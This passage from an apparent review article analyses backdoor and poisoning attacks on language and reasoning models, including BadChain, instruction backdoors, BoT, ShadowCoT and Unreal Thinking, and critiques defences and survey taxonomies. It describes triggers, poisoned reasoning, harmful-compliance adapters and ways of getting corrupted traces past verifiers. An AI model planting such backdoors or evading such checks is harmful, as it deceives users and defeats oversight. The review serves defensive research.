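The smallest and largest LLaMA-2 models have almost the same average. On StrategyQA, the false step becomes less common as LLaMA-2 gets larger, and on Letter, LLaMA-3-8B is more than twice as vulnerable as LLaMA-3-70B. On ASDiv, larger models are more vulnerable within each family, as expected, but LLaMA-3-70B is less vulnerable than LLaMA-2-70B despite being much more accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge exceptions on some tasks but say the overall trend matches GSM8K, a claim the averages do little to support. Their description of weaker models as "too naive" to attack also doesn't fit LLaMA-2-7B, which repeated the false step in 95.0%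 of its StrategyQA answers.

In their replication, Li and colleagues ran the two 70-billion-weight models at reduced precision and the smaller ones at higher precision, which could hide an effect of model size. For LLaMA-2-70B with the same kind of trigger and standard prompting, the average success rate was 42.0%, compared with 71.8% in the original study, though Li and colleagues describe their rates as slightly lower. On CSQA, with the same number of poisoned examples, the rate was 12.9%, compared with 66.4%. The original study used only 122 CSQA questions for this model, but chance alone could hardly produce such a large difference. Reduced precision might explain it, as might some difference in how the two teams ran the model.

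A model needs enough in-context learning ability to pick up the rule. Beyond that, stronger reasoning could help or hinder the attacker, because a model that can follow the pattern may also detect that the result is absurd. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 calculated the attacker's answer as 126%, rejected this as impossible in context and dropped the false step. The researchers had also asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger, which may have made it more likely to catch the error.

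### Reasoning models

Evidence from GPT-4 doesn't show how BadChain would affect models trained to reason at length. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain that such models don't need worked examples. Users therefore have less reason to supply worked examples, which BadChain poisons, although a developer may still include some to show the model how to do a task.

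*DecepChain* (2025), which trains a backdoor into the model's weights, includes BadChain as a comparison. One of the models tested is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Under BadChain, the models gave many wrong answers to triggered questions, but their reasoning seldom changed. The attack still scored highly because the tests count any wrong answer as a success, including answers to hard maths problems that the model couldn't solve anyway. This is evidence against BadChain's effectiveness on the models in that study, but results from a model this small are weak evidence about the large reasoning models that companies now sell.

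### Correct examples and hidden instructions

An attacker can poison worked examples without putting errors in them. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces ICLAttack, which adds a trigger to the examples but keeps their labels correct, so someone who checks them for mistakes will find none. If every example with the trigger is a positive review, the model can learn to associate the trigger with "positive" and give that label to a negative review that contains it.

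The attacker can also state the rule outright. Several companies let people customise an existing model by writing instructions for it, with no training, and share the resulting assistant. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) describes an attack that puts a rule in those instructions, so that the assistant works normally until a trigger appears. The trigger can be a word, a sentence structure or the meaning of the input. The study reports that all three kinds worked and that the assistants stayed useful.

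*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) points out that users usually can't read a customised assistant's instructions, which protects the developer's work but also hides any backdoor in them. Attacks through these instructions are in some ways more practical than BadChain, because the attacker writes the instructions as the assistant's developer, without intercepting anything, and one set of instructions affects everyone who uses the assistant.

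### Backdoor or prompt injection

Xiang and colleagues call BadChain a backdoor, and in their GPT-4 tests it behaved like one, since the poisoned prompt hardly affected answers to questions without the trigger. The model also learns the rule from the poisoned examples, much as it would in fine-tuning.

The argument for calling BadChain prompt injection is that it doesn't change the model. Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, treat BadChain as a backdoor but note that the victim model "remains clean". BackdoorLLM also includes it among backdoor attacks, but lists its method as "CoT Prompt Injection". This matters for defence because the weights contain no backdoor for a scan to find or for retraining on clean data to remove. Deleting the poisoned text removes the attack completely.

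In Xiang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can put the trigger into the user's question as well as poison the examples. Someone who can edit every question doesn't need a trigger, because they could change a number in the question or tell the model to multiply its answer by 2.1.

A trigger is useful when the poisoned prompt stays in place but the attacker no longer controls individual questions. This can happen with a customised assistant or a prompt template that a company buys and reuses. The prompt is then a fixed part of the product, like a downloaded text encoder in an image generator, and "backdoor" is a fair term if it refers to the whole application rather than the model. If the attacker intercepts and rewrites each request, "prompt injection" is a better term.

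### Checking the examples and the reasoning

The simplest defence is to read the prompt. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in their survey, *Rethinking Reasoning*, that close scrutiny of the examples limits this kind of attack. BadChain's examples are easy to spot because the answer to a question about pens can be 10.5, and the false reasoning step repeats the trigger. ICLAttack's examples are harder to spot because their labels are correct. Users of a customised assistant can't use this defence because they can't see the prompt.

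Users may be able to see the model's reasoning, including the false step. Xiang and colleagues argue that people often won't check it because the task is too hard for them, another program uses the answer immediately, or there are too many answers to read. This is plausible, but a program could catch some of the errors. For example, when the right answer to a multiple-choice question is E, BadChain's rule gives F, which isn't one of the options.

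Xiang and colleagues tested two defences that disrupt the examples. Shuffle randomly reorders the reasoning steps in each example, and Shuffle++ scrambles all the words in those steps. Each cell gives the share of GPT-4's answers that contain the false step, then GPT-4's accuracy when the defence is applied to clean examples.

| Task | No defence | Shuffle | Shuffle++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% / 91.2% | 37.7% / 83.6% | 0.4% / 53.5% |
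| MATH | 82.4% / 71.5% | 26.0% / 60.6% | 0.0% / 48.6% |
| ASDiv | 95.6% / 91.4% | 37.8% / 84.5% | 0.8% / 55.4% |
| CSQA | 99.6% / 86.2% | 63.4% / 86.4% | 5.3% / 82.4% |
| StrategyQA | 99.1% / 82.8% | 48.7% / 81.1% | 0.7% / 79.0% |
| Letter | 92.6% / 97.0% | 75.6% / 83.3% | 20.9% / 61.8% |

BadChain describes both defences as ineffective overall because they reduce accuracy. That is reasonable for arithmetic, where scrambling the examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 23 to 38 points. On CSQA and StrategyQA, however, Shuffle++ stopped nearly all attacks and lowered accuracy by less than four points.

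*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2024) proposes having the model reason about a question and checking whether the reasoning supports the answer. The method assumes that an ordinary backdoor goes straight from the trigger to the answer, so the reasoning won't support it. Truong and Le argue that this fails against BadChain, because the false step is part of the reasoning and leads to the answer. In the pen example, the reasoning ends with 10 × 2.1 = 21 and the answer is 21, so the check finds no contradiction, even though nothing in the question justifies that multiplication.

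Truong and Le instead fine-tune the model to recognise poisoned examples and ignore them. They report strong protection against both poisoned prompts and backdoors trained into the weights. But the example triggers they list from their training data include two that Xiang and colleagues used, so success against BadChain with those triggers would not show that the model can recognise new ones. Only the model's owner can do the fine-tuning, so someone who uses a commercial model through its interface can't apply this defence.

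A separate model can check the reasoning without any change to the first one. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, trained a 4-billion-weight model to judge whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. It should catch steps such as an unexplained multiplication by 2.1, whether the rule came from poisoned examples, hidden instructions or altered weights. Its F1 score averaged 93.5% across three families of attack, and it also worked on families absent from its training. Guo and colleagues built their own collection of corrupted reasoning, so the score may not carry over to attacks written by other people. The method also needs access to the reasoning, so it can't help if a service shows only the answer.

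## Backdoors trained into reasoning models

An attacker who controls fine-tuning can go further than BadChain by training a rule about reasoning into the model's weights, where it remains regardless of the prompt. Reasoning models are an obvious target because they write a long chain of thought, or trace, before nearly every answer. The payload can remove the trace, lengthen it or insert a false step.

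### Removing the reasoning

The *BoT* (Breaking of Thought) attack by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trains models to skip their reasoning when a trigger is present. Marco-o1, one of the models they attacked, writes 2.66 times as many tokens as its base model and is 17% more accurate on a maths test. A model that answers at once loses most of that accuracy gain and is more likely to get hard questions wrong.

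The attacker fine-tunes an open model with a low-rank adapter on 200 clean questions, each with a full reasoning trace and an answer, and 200 triggered questions with only an answer. A second version of the attack uses DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer includes a trace for clean questions and omits it for triggered ones. The table shows some results for a trigger that was a short, ordinary question at the end of the prompt.

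| Model | Training | ASR | Trace kept without trigger | Tokens with trigger | Tokens without trigger | Tokens, untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | Fine-tuning | 97.7% | 97.4% | 18 | 1,487 | 1,957 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B | DPO | 99.8% | 96.4% | 641 | 1,831 | 1,952 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | Fine-tuning | 92.9% | 99.9% | 70 | 1,900 | 1,820 |
| QwQ, 32B | Fine-tuning | 94.7% | 96.8% | 10 | 1,212 | 1,919 |
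| Marco-o1, 7B | Fine-tuning | 97.4% | 100.0% | 9 | 904 | 889 |

Simply telling the untouched models to answer without thinking never worked on DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ, and it worked 56.2% of the time on Marco-o1.

The fourth column, which Zhu and colleagues call clean accuracy, measures how often a trace appears rather than how often the answer is right. It also misses changes in the trace. The backdoored QwQ kept its trace on 96.8% of clean questions, but its average output was 37% shorter than the untouched model's. The ASR has a similar weakness, because it counts every output with an empty thinking section as a success. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 still wrote 641 tokens on average when the trigger was present, so it may have moved some of its reasoning into the answer.

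Hu and colleagues, in their survey of reasoning backdoors, point out that this attack leaves no trace for trace-based defences to analyse. But a missing trace is easy to detect if the service shows traces, and a program could then ask the question again. Zhu and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use for the same training: letting users turn off reasoning for easy questions.

### Lengthening the reasoning

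BadThink and BadReasoner make the model's reasoning trace longer, which uses more of the operator's computing power and makes the user wait. According to Hu and colleagues, an overthinking backdoor by Yi and colleagues, the BadReasoner team, has a tunable trigger that makes the model write an excessively long trace.

The extra steps can all be valid and the answer can still be right, so accuracy tests may not detect the attack. An ordinary ASR doesn't measure the harm well either, because the harm depends on how much longer the trace becomes. A better measure is the ratio of trace length with the trigger to trace length without it, compared with the same ratio for a clean model.

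The total cost also depends on how often the trigger appears. If the trigger makes a trace five times as long and appears in 1% of requests, the model generates only about 4% more reasoning overall, although each affected user waits much longer. To run up a large bill, the attacker would have to send many triggered requests or choose a trigger that is common in normal use. Capping trace length would limit the added cost, but it would also cut short some legitimate reasoning on hard problems.

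### Corrupting a step

ShadowCoT trains the model to include a false step in its reasoning. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes each of the attack's training examples as a question containing the trigger, a corrupted reasoning trace and the wrong answer that follows from it. Hu and colleagues report that the attack also alters the model's internal attention pathways. When the trigger appears, the model writes a coherent argument for a wrong conclusion, much as it does under a BadChain attack, but the prompt contains no poisoned examples to find.

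Surveys often group ShadowCoT with DarkMind and SABER, although the latter two don't necessarily change the weights of the model that gives the answer. In DarkMind, a malicious developer writes a hidden rule into a customised assistant's instructions. The trigger is a phrase in the model's own reasoning, not in the user's question. For example, a rule that applies whenever the reasoning includes a multiplication could affect a question that never mentions multiplying, so checking what users type would not find the trigger.

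SABER targets programming. Foerster and colleagues describe a victim who takes a prompt from a maliciously tuned model and gives it to a second model that writes code. The reasoning in the prompt contains a changed operator, such as "less than" in place of "at most", so the code compiles but does the wrong thing. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), however, lists SABER among attacks that work through the prompt and don't change the weights. Both descriptions could be partly right if the attacker alters the model that writes the reasoning but not the one that writes the code. Similarly, a poisoned text encoder can cause a clean denoiser to produce the wrong image.

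### Unreal Thinking and its two stages

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unreal Thinking*, trained models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present and to write a reasoning trace that supports the harmful answer. Their attacker can't alter the original model, but publishes a low-rank adapter for it, advertised as a reasoning upgrade, which users install themselves.

A model writes its reasoning trace and answer as one continuous text, and Chang and colleagues argue that training it to change both at once is unstable. The trigger may become unreliable, or the model may get worse at normal tasks. Suitable training data is also scarce, because public collections of harmful requests usually contain answers but no traces, and safety-trained models often refuse to write the traces.

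The first stage teaches only the answer. It uses 500 triggered requests, each with a harmless or refusing trace followed by a harmful answer, along with 5,000 maths problems with traces and 1,000 benign examples. The model learns to give a harmful answer when the trigger is present, even after a harmless or refusing trace.

The second stage teaches the trace. It reuses 80 of the 500 examples and replaces their harmless traces with ones that fit the answers. Chang and colleagues produce these by working backwards from each answer. Another model writes and revises candidate traces, and a program keeps the one closest in meaning to the answer. The distance between a trace R and an answer O is

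$$d(R,O)=\lVert E(R)-E(O)\rVert$$

where E turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average distance was 34.75 for the harmless traces and 22.58 for the new ones. A small distance means that the two texts are about similar things. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

#### What each stage adds

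The table gives results on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with one attempt at each. The last two columns show how often the trace followed the attacker's pattern when the trigger was present.

| Model | ASR, untouched | ASR, stage 1 | ASR, stage 2 | ASR, stage 2, no trigger | Trace, stage 1 | Trace, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 19% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 100% | 99% | 3% | 0% | 99% |
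| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first stage alone produces a complete backdoor. The second stage doesn't make harmful answers more common and changes only the trace.

Chang and colleagues say the advantage of their method over simpler training is that it keeps the payload hidden when the trigger is absent. With the trigger, all three models trained with a baseline called LRFT, which appears to be ordinary fine-tuning of an adapter, also complied with 99% of harmful requests. But without it, they still complied with 54%, 14% and 53%.

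The clean data may account for some of this difference. In a separate test with 5,000 clean examples, DeepSeek-7B complied with 12% of untriggered AdvBench requests and Llama with 15%. With 6,000, neither model complied with any. But the results of this test are erratic. With 4,000 clean examples, the attack on Qwen succeeded on 100% of AdvBench and 27% of StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, while the attack on Llama succeeded on 48% of AdvBench and 96% of StrongREJECT. These large, opposite gaps suggest that the training or the scoring was unstable, so no single figure from this test is strong evidence.

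The backdoor lowered general-knowledge scores by only about a point. Chang and colleagues report that maths scores on GSM8K rose from 39% to 81% for DeepSeek-7B and from 79% to 93% for Llama, and they attribute the gains to the added maths examples. The comparison is misleading because the models had five attempts at each problem for the higher scores and apparently only one for the lower scores. With one attempt, DeepSeek-7B improved to 51% and Llama fell to 76%.

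All three attacked models are small chat models that learned to write reasoning traces during this training. The study shows that an adapter can carry a backdoor that controls both the trace and the answer, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work on a model with extensive reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-R1.

Chang and colleagues also trained versions on data in which the traces turned to reflecting on safety but the answers stayed harmful. These models still gave harmful answers to between 61% and 99% of triggered requests on the first attempt. A model can therefore learn to write a trace that contradicts its answer, so changing the trace alone might not change the answer.

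### Why a corrupted trace need not change the answer

Foerster and colleagues poisoned only the reasoning trace. Each poisoned training example had a genuine question and a clean final answer, with a wrong turn in the reasoning between them. This poison is harder to spot because thousands of words of reasoning are harder to check than a short answer, and clean traces also contain false starts. The trigger is a particular kind of maths problem, however the user words it, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the question.

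One such problem is to find the last three digits of x factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to x. The poisoned trace begins normally but then switches to multiplying the first x Fibonacci numbers, based on a false claim that the two problems are equivalent. For x = 5, the correct answer is 120, but the Fibonacci product is 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 30.

The researchers linked four problems in a chain, with a separate set of training examples leading from each problem to the next. No single example contained the whole false rule, but they hoped the model would combine the links. They added these examples to an existing reasoning dataset and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a low-rank adapter.

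The table shows the results on 400 test questions, 100 for each problem. A diverted trace or answer is one that solves a different problem in the chain. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Poisoned examples | Diverted traces | Diverted answers | Diverted answers per diverted trace | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.00% | 0.00% | – | 73.00% |
| 80 | 10.25% | 3.25% | 32% | 67.00% |
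| 120 | 23.75% | 5.50% | 23% | 67.25% |
| 160 | 30.75% | 4.50% | 15% | 66.00% |
| 200 | 58.00% | 11.75% | 20% | 67.50% |
| 240 | 57.50% | 13.00% | 23% | 66.75% |
| 280 | 63.75% | 14.00% | 22% | 68.00% |

With 280 poisoned examples, almost two-thirds of the traces were diverted, but the model still answered 68% of the questions correctly, only five percentage points fewer than when no traces were diverted. Foerster and colleagues note that diverted answers became more common as they added poisoned examples. The fourth column suggests that this happened because more traces were diverted, not because each diverted trace had more influence on the answer. With 120 or more poisoned examples, there were only 15 to 23 diverted answers for every 100 diverted traces.

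Spreading a false rule over several examples made the poison harder to find but much less effective. The model combined the links to get from the first problem to the last in at most 3% of traces.

#### How the model recovers

One explanation from Foerster and colleagues is that a reasoning model can notice that something is wrong and try another approach. In the factorial example, it might reach 30, check it by multiplying 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 and return to 120. BoT removes this safeguard because the model writes no trace in which to correct itself.

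Another explanation is that the trace may not produce the answer. A model can know from pre-training how to solve a problem and use that knowledge regardless of what it wrote in the trace. Foerster and colleagues cite an experiment in which hints influenced the answers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, but the models left the hints out of their traces 59% and 81% of the time, respectively.

The output format may also separate the reasoning trace from the answer. Many reasoning models write one marker before the trace and another before the answer. Foerster and colleagues found that their model tended to return to its normal logic at the answer marker, as if it had learned the false rule only for the thinking section.

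Foerster and colleagues' model mostly gave correct answers after false traces. They describe this as an emergent form of robustness, but their training data also encouraged it. In every poisoned example, a clean answer followed a diverted trace, so fine-tuning taught the model not to let a false turn in the trace change its answer. ShadowCoT and Unreal Thinking poison the answer too. In the first stage of Unreal Thinking, the model learned to give harmful answers after harmless traces. As in Foerster and colleagues' experiment, its answers resembled those in the training data more than they followed from the trace.

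The study is therefore good evidence that poisoning only the trace doesn't reliably change answers. It doesn't show that reasoning protects a model from an attacker who can poison both the trace and the answers. A fairer test would be to train the same model twice on the same diverted traces, once with clean answers and once with wrong ones.

Poisoning barely changed scores on two of three general tests. On the third, a competition maths exam called AIME, all nine poisoned models scored between 23.3% and 36.6%, compared with 43.3% for a clean model trained the same way. The exam has only 30 questions and the clean score comes from one model, so the real drop may be smaller.

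*Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoored reasoning models can often describe their own triggers. Chang and colleagues cite it as evidence that a reasoning trace can sound harmless while the model behaves maliciously. Reading traces may therefore expose a backdoor but can't rule one out.

### Training the model to recover

Chang and colleagues tried to repair their backdoored models without knowing the trigger. They fine-tuned the models on traces that first consider whether a request is safe, then work on the task, then check the result against the safety analysis. On the first attempt, the attack success rate with the trigger fell to between 0% and 1% on both sets of harmful requests.

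The repaired models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous, outright refusals of safe prompts rose from 15% to 34% for DeepSeek-7B, from 16% to 30% for Qwen and from 14% to 22% for Llama. But Qwen and Llama also complied fully with more unsafe prompts, rising from 3% to 10% for Qwen and from 4% to 10% for Llama. Maths scores with five attempts fell by one or two points.

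Like preference training on safety, this defence directly counters the backdoor's payload. It would probably be less effective against a backdoor that causes arithmetic errors, because a safety check would not flag them.

In *Thought Purity*, Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) set a more ambitious goal. They want the model to recognise a false step, ignore it and still give the right answer. They build training examples in which one tag marks the question as suspicious and a pair of tags encloses the false step. They then use reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for a correct, properly formatted answer and one for using the tags correctly.

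They tested this only against BadChain's poisoned prompts, not against backdoors in the weights. The table gives the results for two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models, before and after training.

| Model | Task | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama version) | Letter | 47.33% → 51.33% | 61.33% → 66.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama version) | CSQA | 27.68% → 24.98% | 67.81% → 66.09% |
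| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama version) | GSM8K | 29.42% → 26.00% | 76.95% → 75.66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama version) | StrategyQA | 38.52% → 34.93% | 69.79% → 70.99% |
| Qwen3-8B | Letter | 78.00% → 76.00% | 74.00% → 75.33% |
| Qwen3-8B | CSQA | 69.21% → 68.06% | 82.39% → 81.33% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 62.77% → 58.91% | 85.82% → 86.05% |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 90.22% → 88.21% | 73.12% → 73.55% |

The defence lowers accuracy only slightly, but it also has little effect on the ASR, which fell by one to four points in seven of the eight tests and rose by four in the other. These results hardly support the abstract's claim that the method significantly reduces the ASR. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers did worse, raising Qwen3's ASR on GSM8K to 72.86%. Xue and colleagues also say that their ideal response, in which the model gives a warning and ignores the false step entirely, rarely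 occurred.

The figures before training show that BadChain can work on small reasoning models, although the DecepChain study found that it seldom changed their reasoning.

Thought Purity had a larger effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. On StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no, the ASR fell from 68.47% to 22.79%. But accuracy on the attacked questions reached only 50.48%, about the same as guessing, compared with 77.23% on clean questions. The model had mostly stopped writing the false step but had not recovered its ability to answer correctly. A defence therefore needs to restore correct answers as well as remove suspicious text from the trace.

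### Checking the trace with a separate model

Guo and colleagues train TraceGuard, a separate verifier, to recognise three kinds of corruption: a step that uses a rule with no basis in the question, a hidden condition that switches the model to different reasoning, and an answer chosen first and justified afterwards. TraceGuard should also catch BadChain's false steps.

The verifier first learns from 4,000 traces with a label on every step. After this stage, it relied too much on wording. In one trace, the required calculation, 813 − 125, had been changed to 813 + 125, and the verifier missed the change because the surrounding text looked normal. It then approved the next step, whose arithmetic was correct but started from the wrong result. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the verifier for finding the unsupported steps, giving the right verdict and making the verdict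 agree with the labels.

The 4-billion-weight verifier averaged 93.5% F1 on a strict measure that counts a verdict only if the label on every step is also right. The same model averaged about 60% without the special training. A much larger commercial model, GPT-5.6-Terra, scored above 99% with instructions alone. Guo and colleagues prefer a small local verifier because it responds faster and doesn't send private reasoning to another company.

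The test traces came from Guo and colleagues' own collection, not from backdoored models, and the source of a trace seems to affect a verifier's score. In a smaller experiment, a verifier trained only on traces from GPT-5.6-Terra scored 82.5% on new traces from that model and 72.4% on traces from Qwen-Plus. Changing the subject also lowered scores. A verifier trained only on common-sense questions scored 48.4 points lower on symbolic problems.

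Guo and colleagues also tested the verifier against an attacker who could rewrite a trace up to 20 times and see each verdict. The attacker got a corrupted trace past the trained 4-billion-weight verifier in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 80.0% for the same model without the training.

Because TraceGuard doesn't retrain the model that answers questions, it can't reduce that model's accuracy. It can disrupt normal use through false alarms, though. The 4-billion-weight verifier wrongly flagged 7.0% of sound traces. If 10 of every 10,000 traces were corrupted, it would wrongly flag about 700 sound ones and catch at most 10 corrupted ones. An operator could respond to an alarm by requesting a second answer or a closer check, but blocking every flagged answer would be hard to justify where attacks are rare.

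TraceGuard also covers only some of the backdoors that affect reasoning. It has no trace to examine when BoT succeeds. Guo and colleagues exclude attacks such as BadThink, because a needlessly long trace can still be logically sound, and suggest monitoring computing use as well. The verifier checks only whether steps follow from one another, so catching a coherent trace that leads to a dangerous answer would require a different filter.

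## How the techniques are classified

Published surveys classify attacks by different features, and some put an attack in a class whose definition it doesn't meet. This makes it difficult for a defender facing a new attack to look up its class and learn which defences apply.

### Six ways of sorting

BackdoorLLM (Li et al.) sorts attacks by what the attacker manipulates: training data, weights, hidden states (the model's internal activations) or the chain of thought. It rates data poisoning as highly practical, weight editing and chain-of-thought attacks as moderately practical, and activation steering as the least practical.

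Zhou and colleagues sort attacks by stage. An attack belongs to pre-training, fine-tuning or inference, which is when people use the finished model.

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) divides backdoor attacks into input-based, weight-based, reasoning-based and agent-based classes. It lists all four under training-phase attacks, although it includes BadChain, which involves no training. It defines input-based attacks as changes to the training data, but this class includes an attack that writes its rule into a customised assistant's instructions and another that plants false documents in a database the model consults.

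Hu and colleagues' survey of reasoning backdoors sorts attacks by what happens to the model's reasoning. In an associative attack, the trigger produces the payload directly, bypassing the model's reasoning. In a passive attack, the model follows a rule that the attacker embedded. In an active attack, the model infers the rule from poisoned examples.

The distinction between passive and active attacks is hard to apply. Hu and colleagues classify ICLAttack as active and an earlier attack as passive, although both poison worked examples. Xu and Parhi describe BadAgent, an attack on agents, where the terms have another meaning. There, an attack is active if the trigger is in the user's instruction and passive if the agent comes across it in its environment.

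*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) classifies attacks by both the attacker's capabilities and the stage affected. Three of its four classes are attacks on pre-trained models that users will fine-tune in full, attacks on models that users will adapt by training a few weights, and attacks on the final model. The fourth class, attacks on large language models, is defined by the kind of model, so an attack on a large model that users will fine-tune fits two classes. This scheme still comes closest to sorting attacks by persistence, because a backdoor has to survive any fine-tuning by the user.

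*Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of 574 technical papers, sorts backdoors in language models by how the attacker plants them: data poisoning, training manipulation or parameter modification.

### Three attacks in five schemes

The table shows how five of these schemes classify three attacks: BadChain, which poisons worked examples; Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), which poisons fine-tuning data; and BadEdit, which edits weights.

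| Scheme | BadChain | VPI | BadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chain of thought | Data poisoning | Weight poisoning |
| Zhou and colleagues | Inference | Fine-tuning | Pre-training |
| Xu and Parhi | Reasoning-based | Input-based | Weight-based |
| Hu and colleagues | Active | Associative | Not included |
| *Safety at Scale* | Data poisoning | Training manipulation | Parameter modification |

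Every scheme puts the attacks it includes in separate classes, but for different reasons, and some of the labels are misleading. Zhou and colleagues file BadEdit under pre-training, although its attacker edits a model that has already been pre-trained. The label makes sense for a victim who downloads the edited model and then fine-tunes it, because the backdoor is there before fine-tuning begins. But a developer who took the label literally might search a pre-training corpus for poison and find nothing. The Trojan Activation Attack (TA²) has the same label, even though its attacker alters activations while the model is running.

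*Safety at Scale* says data-poisoning attackers add triggers to training data and then train a model on it. VPI fits this description, but the survey classifies it as training manipulation. BadChain doesn't fit, because its poisoned examples are in a prompt and nobody trains on them.

The schemes also group attacks differently. In their survey, Xu and Parhi put BoT, which trains a reasoning model to skip its reasoning, in the same class as BadChain because both affect reasoning. Hu and colleagues group BoT with VPI because both create a shortcut from trigger to payload.

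The same technique can be classified inconsistently even within a single survey. The composite attack spreads its trigger over several parts of a prompt. Zhou and colleagues discuss it among the fine-tuning attacks in their survey, but list it under pre-training in their summary table.

#### Labels for access

Many surveys describe the attacker's access as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Roughly, a white-box attacker can see and change everything relevant, a black-box attacker can't see inside the model, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Surveys can differ on the access required for the same attack. In VPI, someone adds poisoned examples to the data used to teach a model to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues call this attack black-box, Zhou and colleagues call it grey-box, and Xu and Parhi say that input-based attacks, including VPI, need full access to the training data.

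Li and colleagues also classify chain-of-thought attacks as needing internal information about the model, but BadChain doesn't need any, since it worked on GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary interface. A description of what the attacker can do, such as "can add examples to the fine-tuning data", is more useful than any of these labels.

### When a class names the target

BackdoorLLM classifies some attacks by what the attacker changes to plant the backdoor, which can be data, weights or hidden states. Its chain-of-thought class is instead based on what the attack targets, the reasoning the model writes. An attack can therefore belong to two classes. In Unreal Thinking, for example, the attacker fine-tunes a model on corrupted reasoning traces. This is data poisoning because the attacker corrupts the training data, and it is also a chain-of-thought attack because it affects the model's reasoning.

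This problem doesn't arise in the benchmark in practice because its only chain-of-thought attack, BadChain, works through the prompt. If the class were called "prompt", all four names would describe what the attacker changes, and Unreal Thinking would clearly be data poisoning. Xu and Parhi's agent-based class has a similar problem because it is named after the system under attack. BadAgent poisons fine-tuning data, so it would also fit their input-based class.

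The boundary between data poisoning and weight poisoning is also unclear. Li and colleagues say that weight poisoning can include changing the loss function during training, but they assume a data-poisoning attacker has full control over training. An attacker who writes poisoned examples and adds a special loss term fits both classes.

### Schemes for image generators

One way to classify attacks on image generators is by the component the attacker changes. Rickrolling and TWIST alter the text encoder, while BadT2I and EvilEdit alter the denoiser. A victim can use this classification to decide which part to replace, except after an attack such as Hydra, which changes both.

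Another way to classify attacks on image generators is by what they change in the picture. BadT2I covers changes to a patch of pixels, an object or a style. The Stable Diffusion 3 study's categories are the whole prompt, an object, a style and an action. The two lists share only objects and styles, so their results are hard to combine. The type of change still matters for testing, because a program that recognises a fixed patch can't detect whether one person is touching another.

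*Safety at Scale* is the best candidate for a scheme that covers language models, image generators and chain-of-thought reasoning, since it reviews attacks on all three. The other surveys concentrate on language models, and Hu and colleagues restrict theirs to text. But *Safety at Scale* classifies attacks on diffusion models separately, with classes for training manipulation and data poisoning but none for parameter modification. EvilEdit and TWIST, which calculate changes to the weights directly, therefore have no obvious place in it. The survey does describe direct edits to cross-attention layers like EvilEdit's, but as a way for developers to erase unwanted concepts.

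The class names also change meaning between model types. For diffusion models, training manipulation mostly covers attacks with a visual trigger, such as a pattern hidden in the random noise that generation starts from, while data poisoning covers attacks with a trigger in the prompt. The survey classifies Rickrolling and BadT2I as data poisoning because Rickrolling pairs triggered prompts with target prompts and BadT2I pairs them with target pictures. In both attacks, the attacker controls the training and changes the loss, although the survey says that data-poisoning attackers don't interfere with training.

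None of these surveys uses a single scheme for all three kinds of system, partly because they are organised by model type. Each type gets classes that suit the attacks researchers have tried on it.

### Attacks that have no trigger

Some surveys include attacks that aren't backdoors in the usual sense. Hu and colleagues describe backdoors as having a trigger, but their active class includes "error injection", in which the attacker inserts a mistake into the model's reasoning while it works on a question, or gives it a wrong answer before it starts. The model then carries the mistake through to its conclusion. The attacker intervenes each time instead of planting a hidden rule that a trigger activates.

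The injected mistake would be better described as "prompt injection" or "adversarial input" than as a trigger. If it counted as a trigger, so would almost any misleading text in a prompt.

The class also includes SLEEK, which uses step-by-step questions to recover knowledge that developers tried to make a model forget. SLEEK is closer to a jailbreak than to a backdoor attack, because the attacker exploits a failure of the forgetting method and plants nothing in the model.

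A summary table in the same survey shows the difference. It gives the loss of accuracy on clean inputs for four of the ten active attacks: BadChain, ICLAttack, an attack on system prompts and one on robots and other embodied agents. For the other six, which include the error-injection attacks and SLEEK, the entry is "not applicable" or missing. This would make sense if most of the six have no trigger, because there would then be no separate untriggered condition to measure.

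One of the six is a borderline case. The attacker plants documents with false reasoning in a database that the model searches before answering. These documents affect the answer only when a question leads the model to retrieve them, so the question's subject acts somewhat like a trigger.

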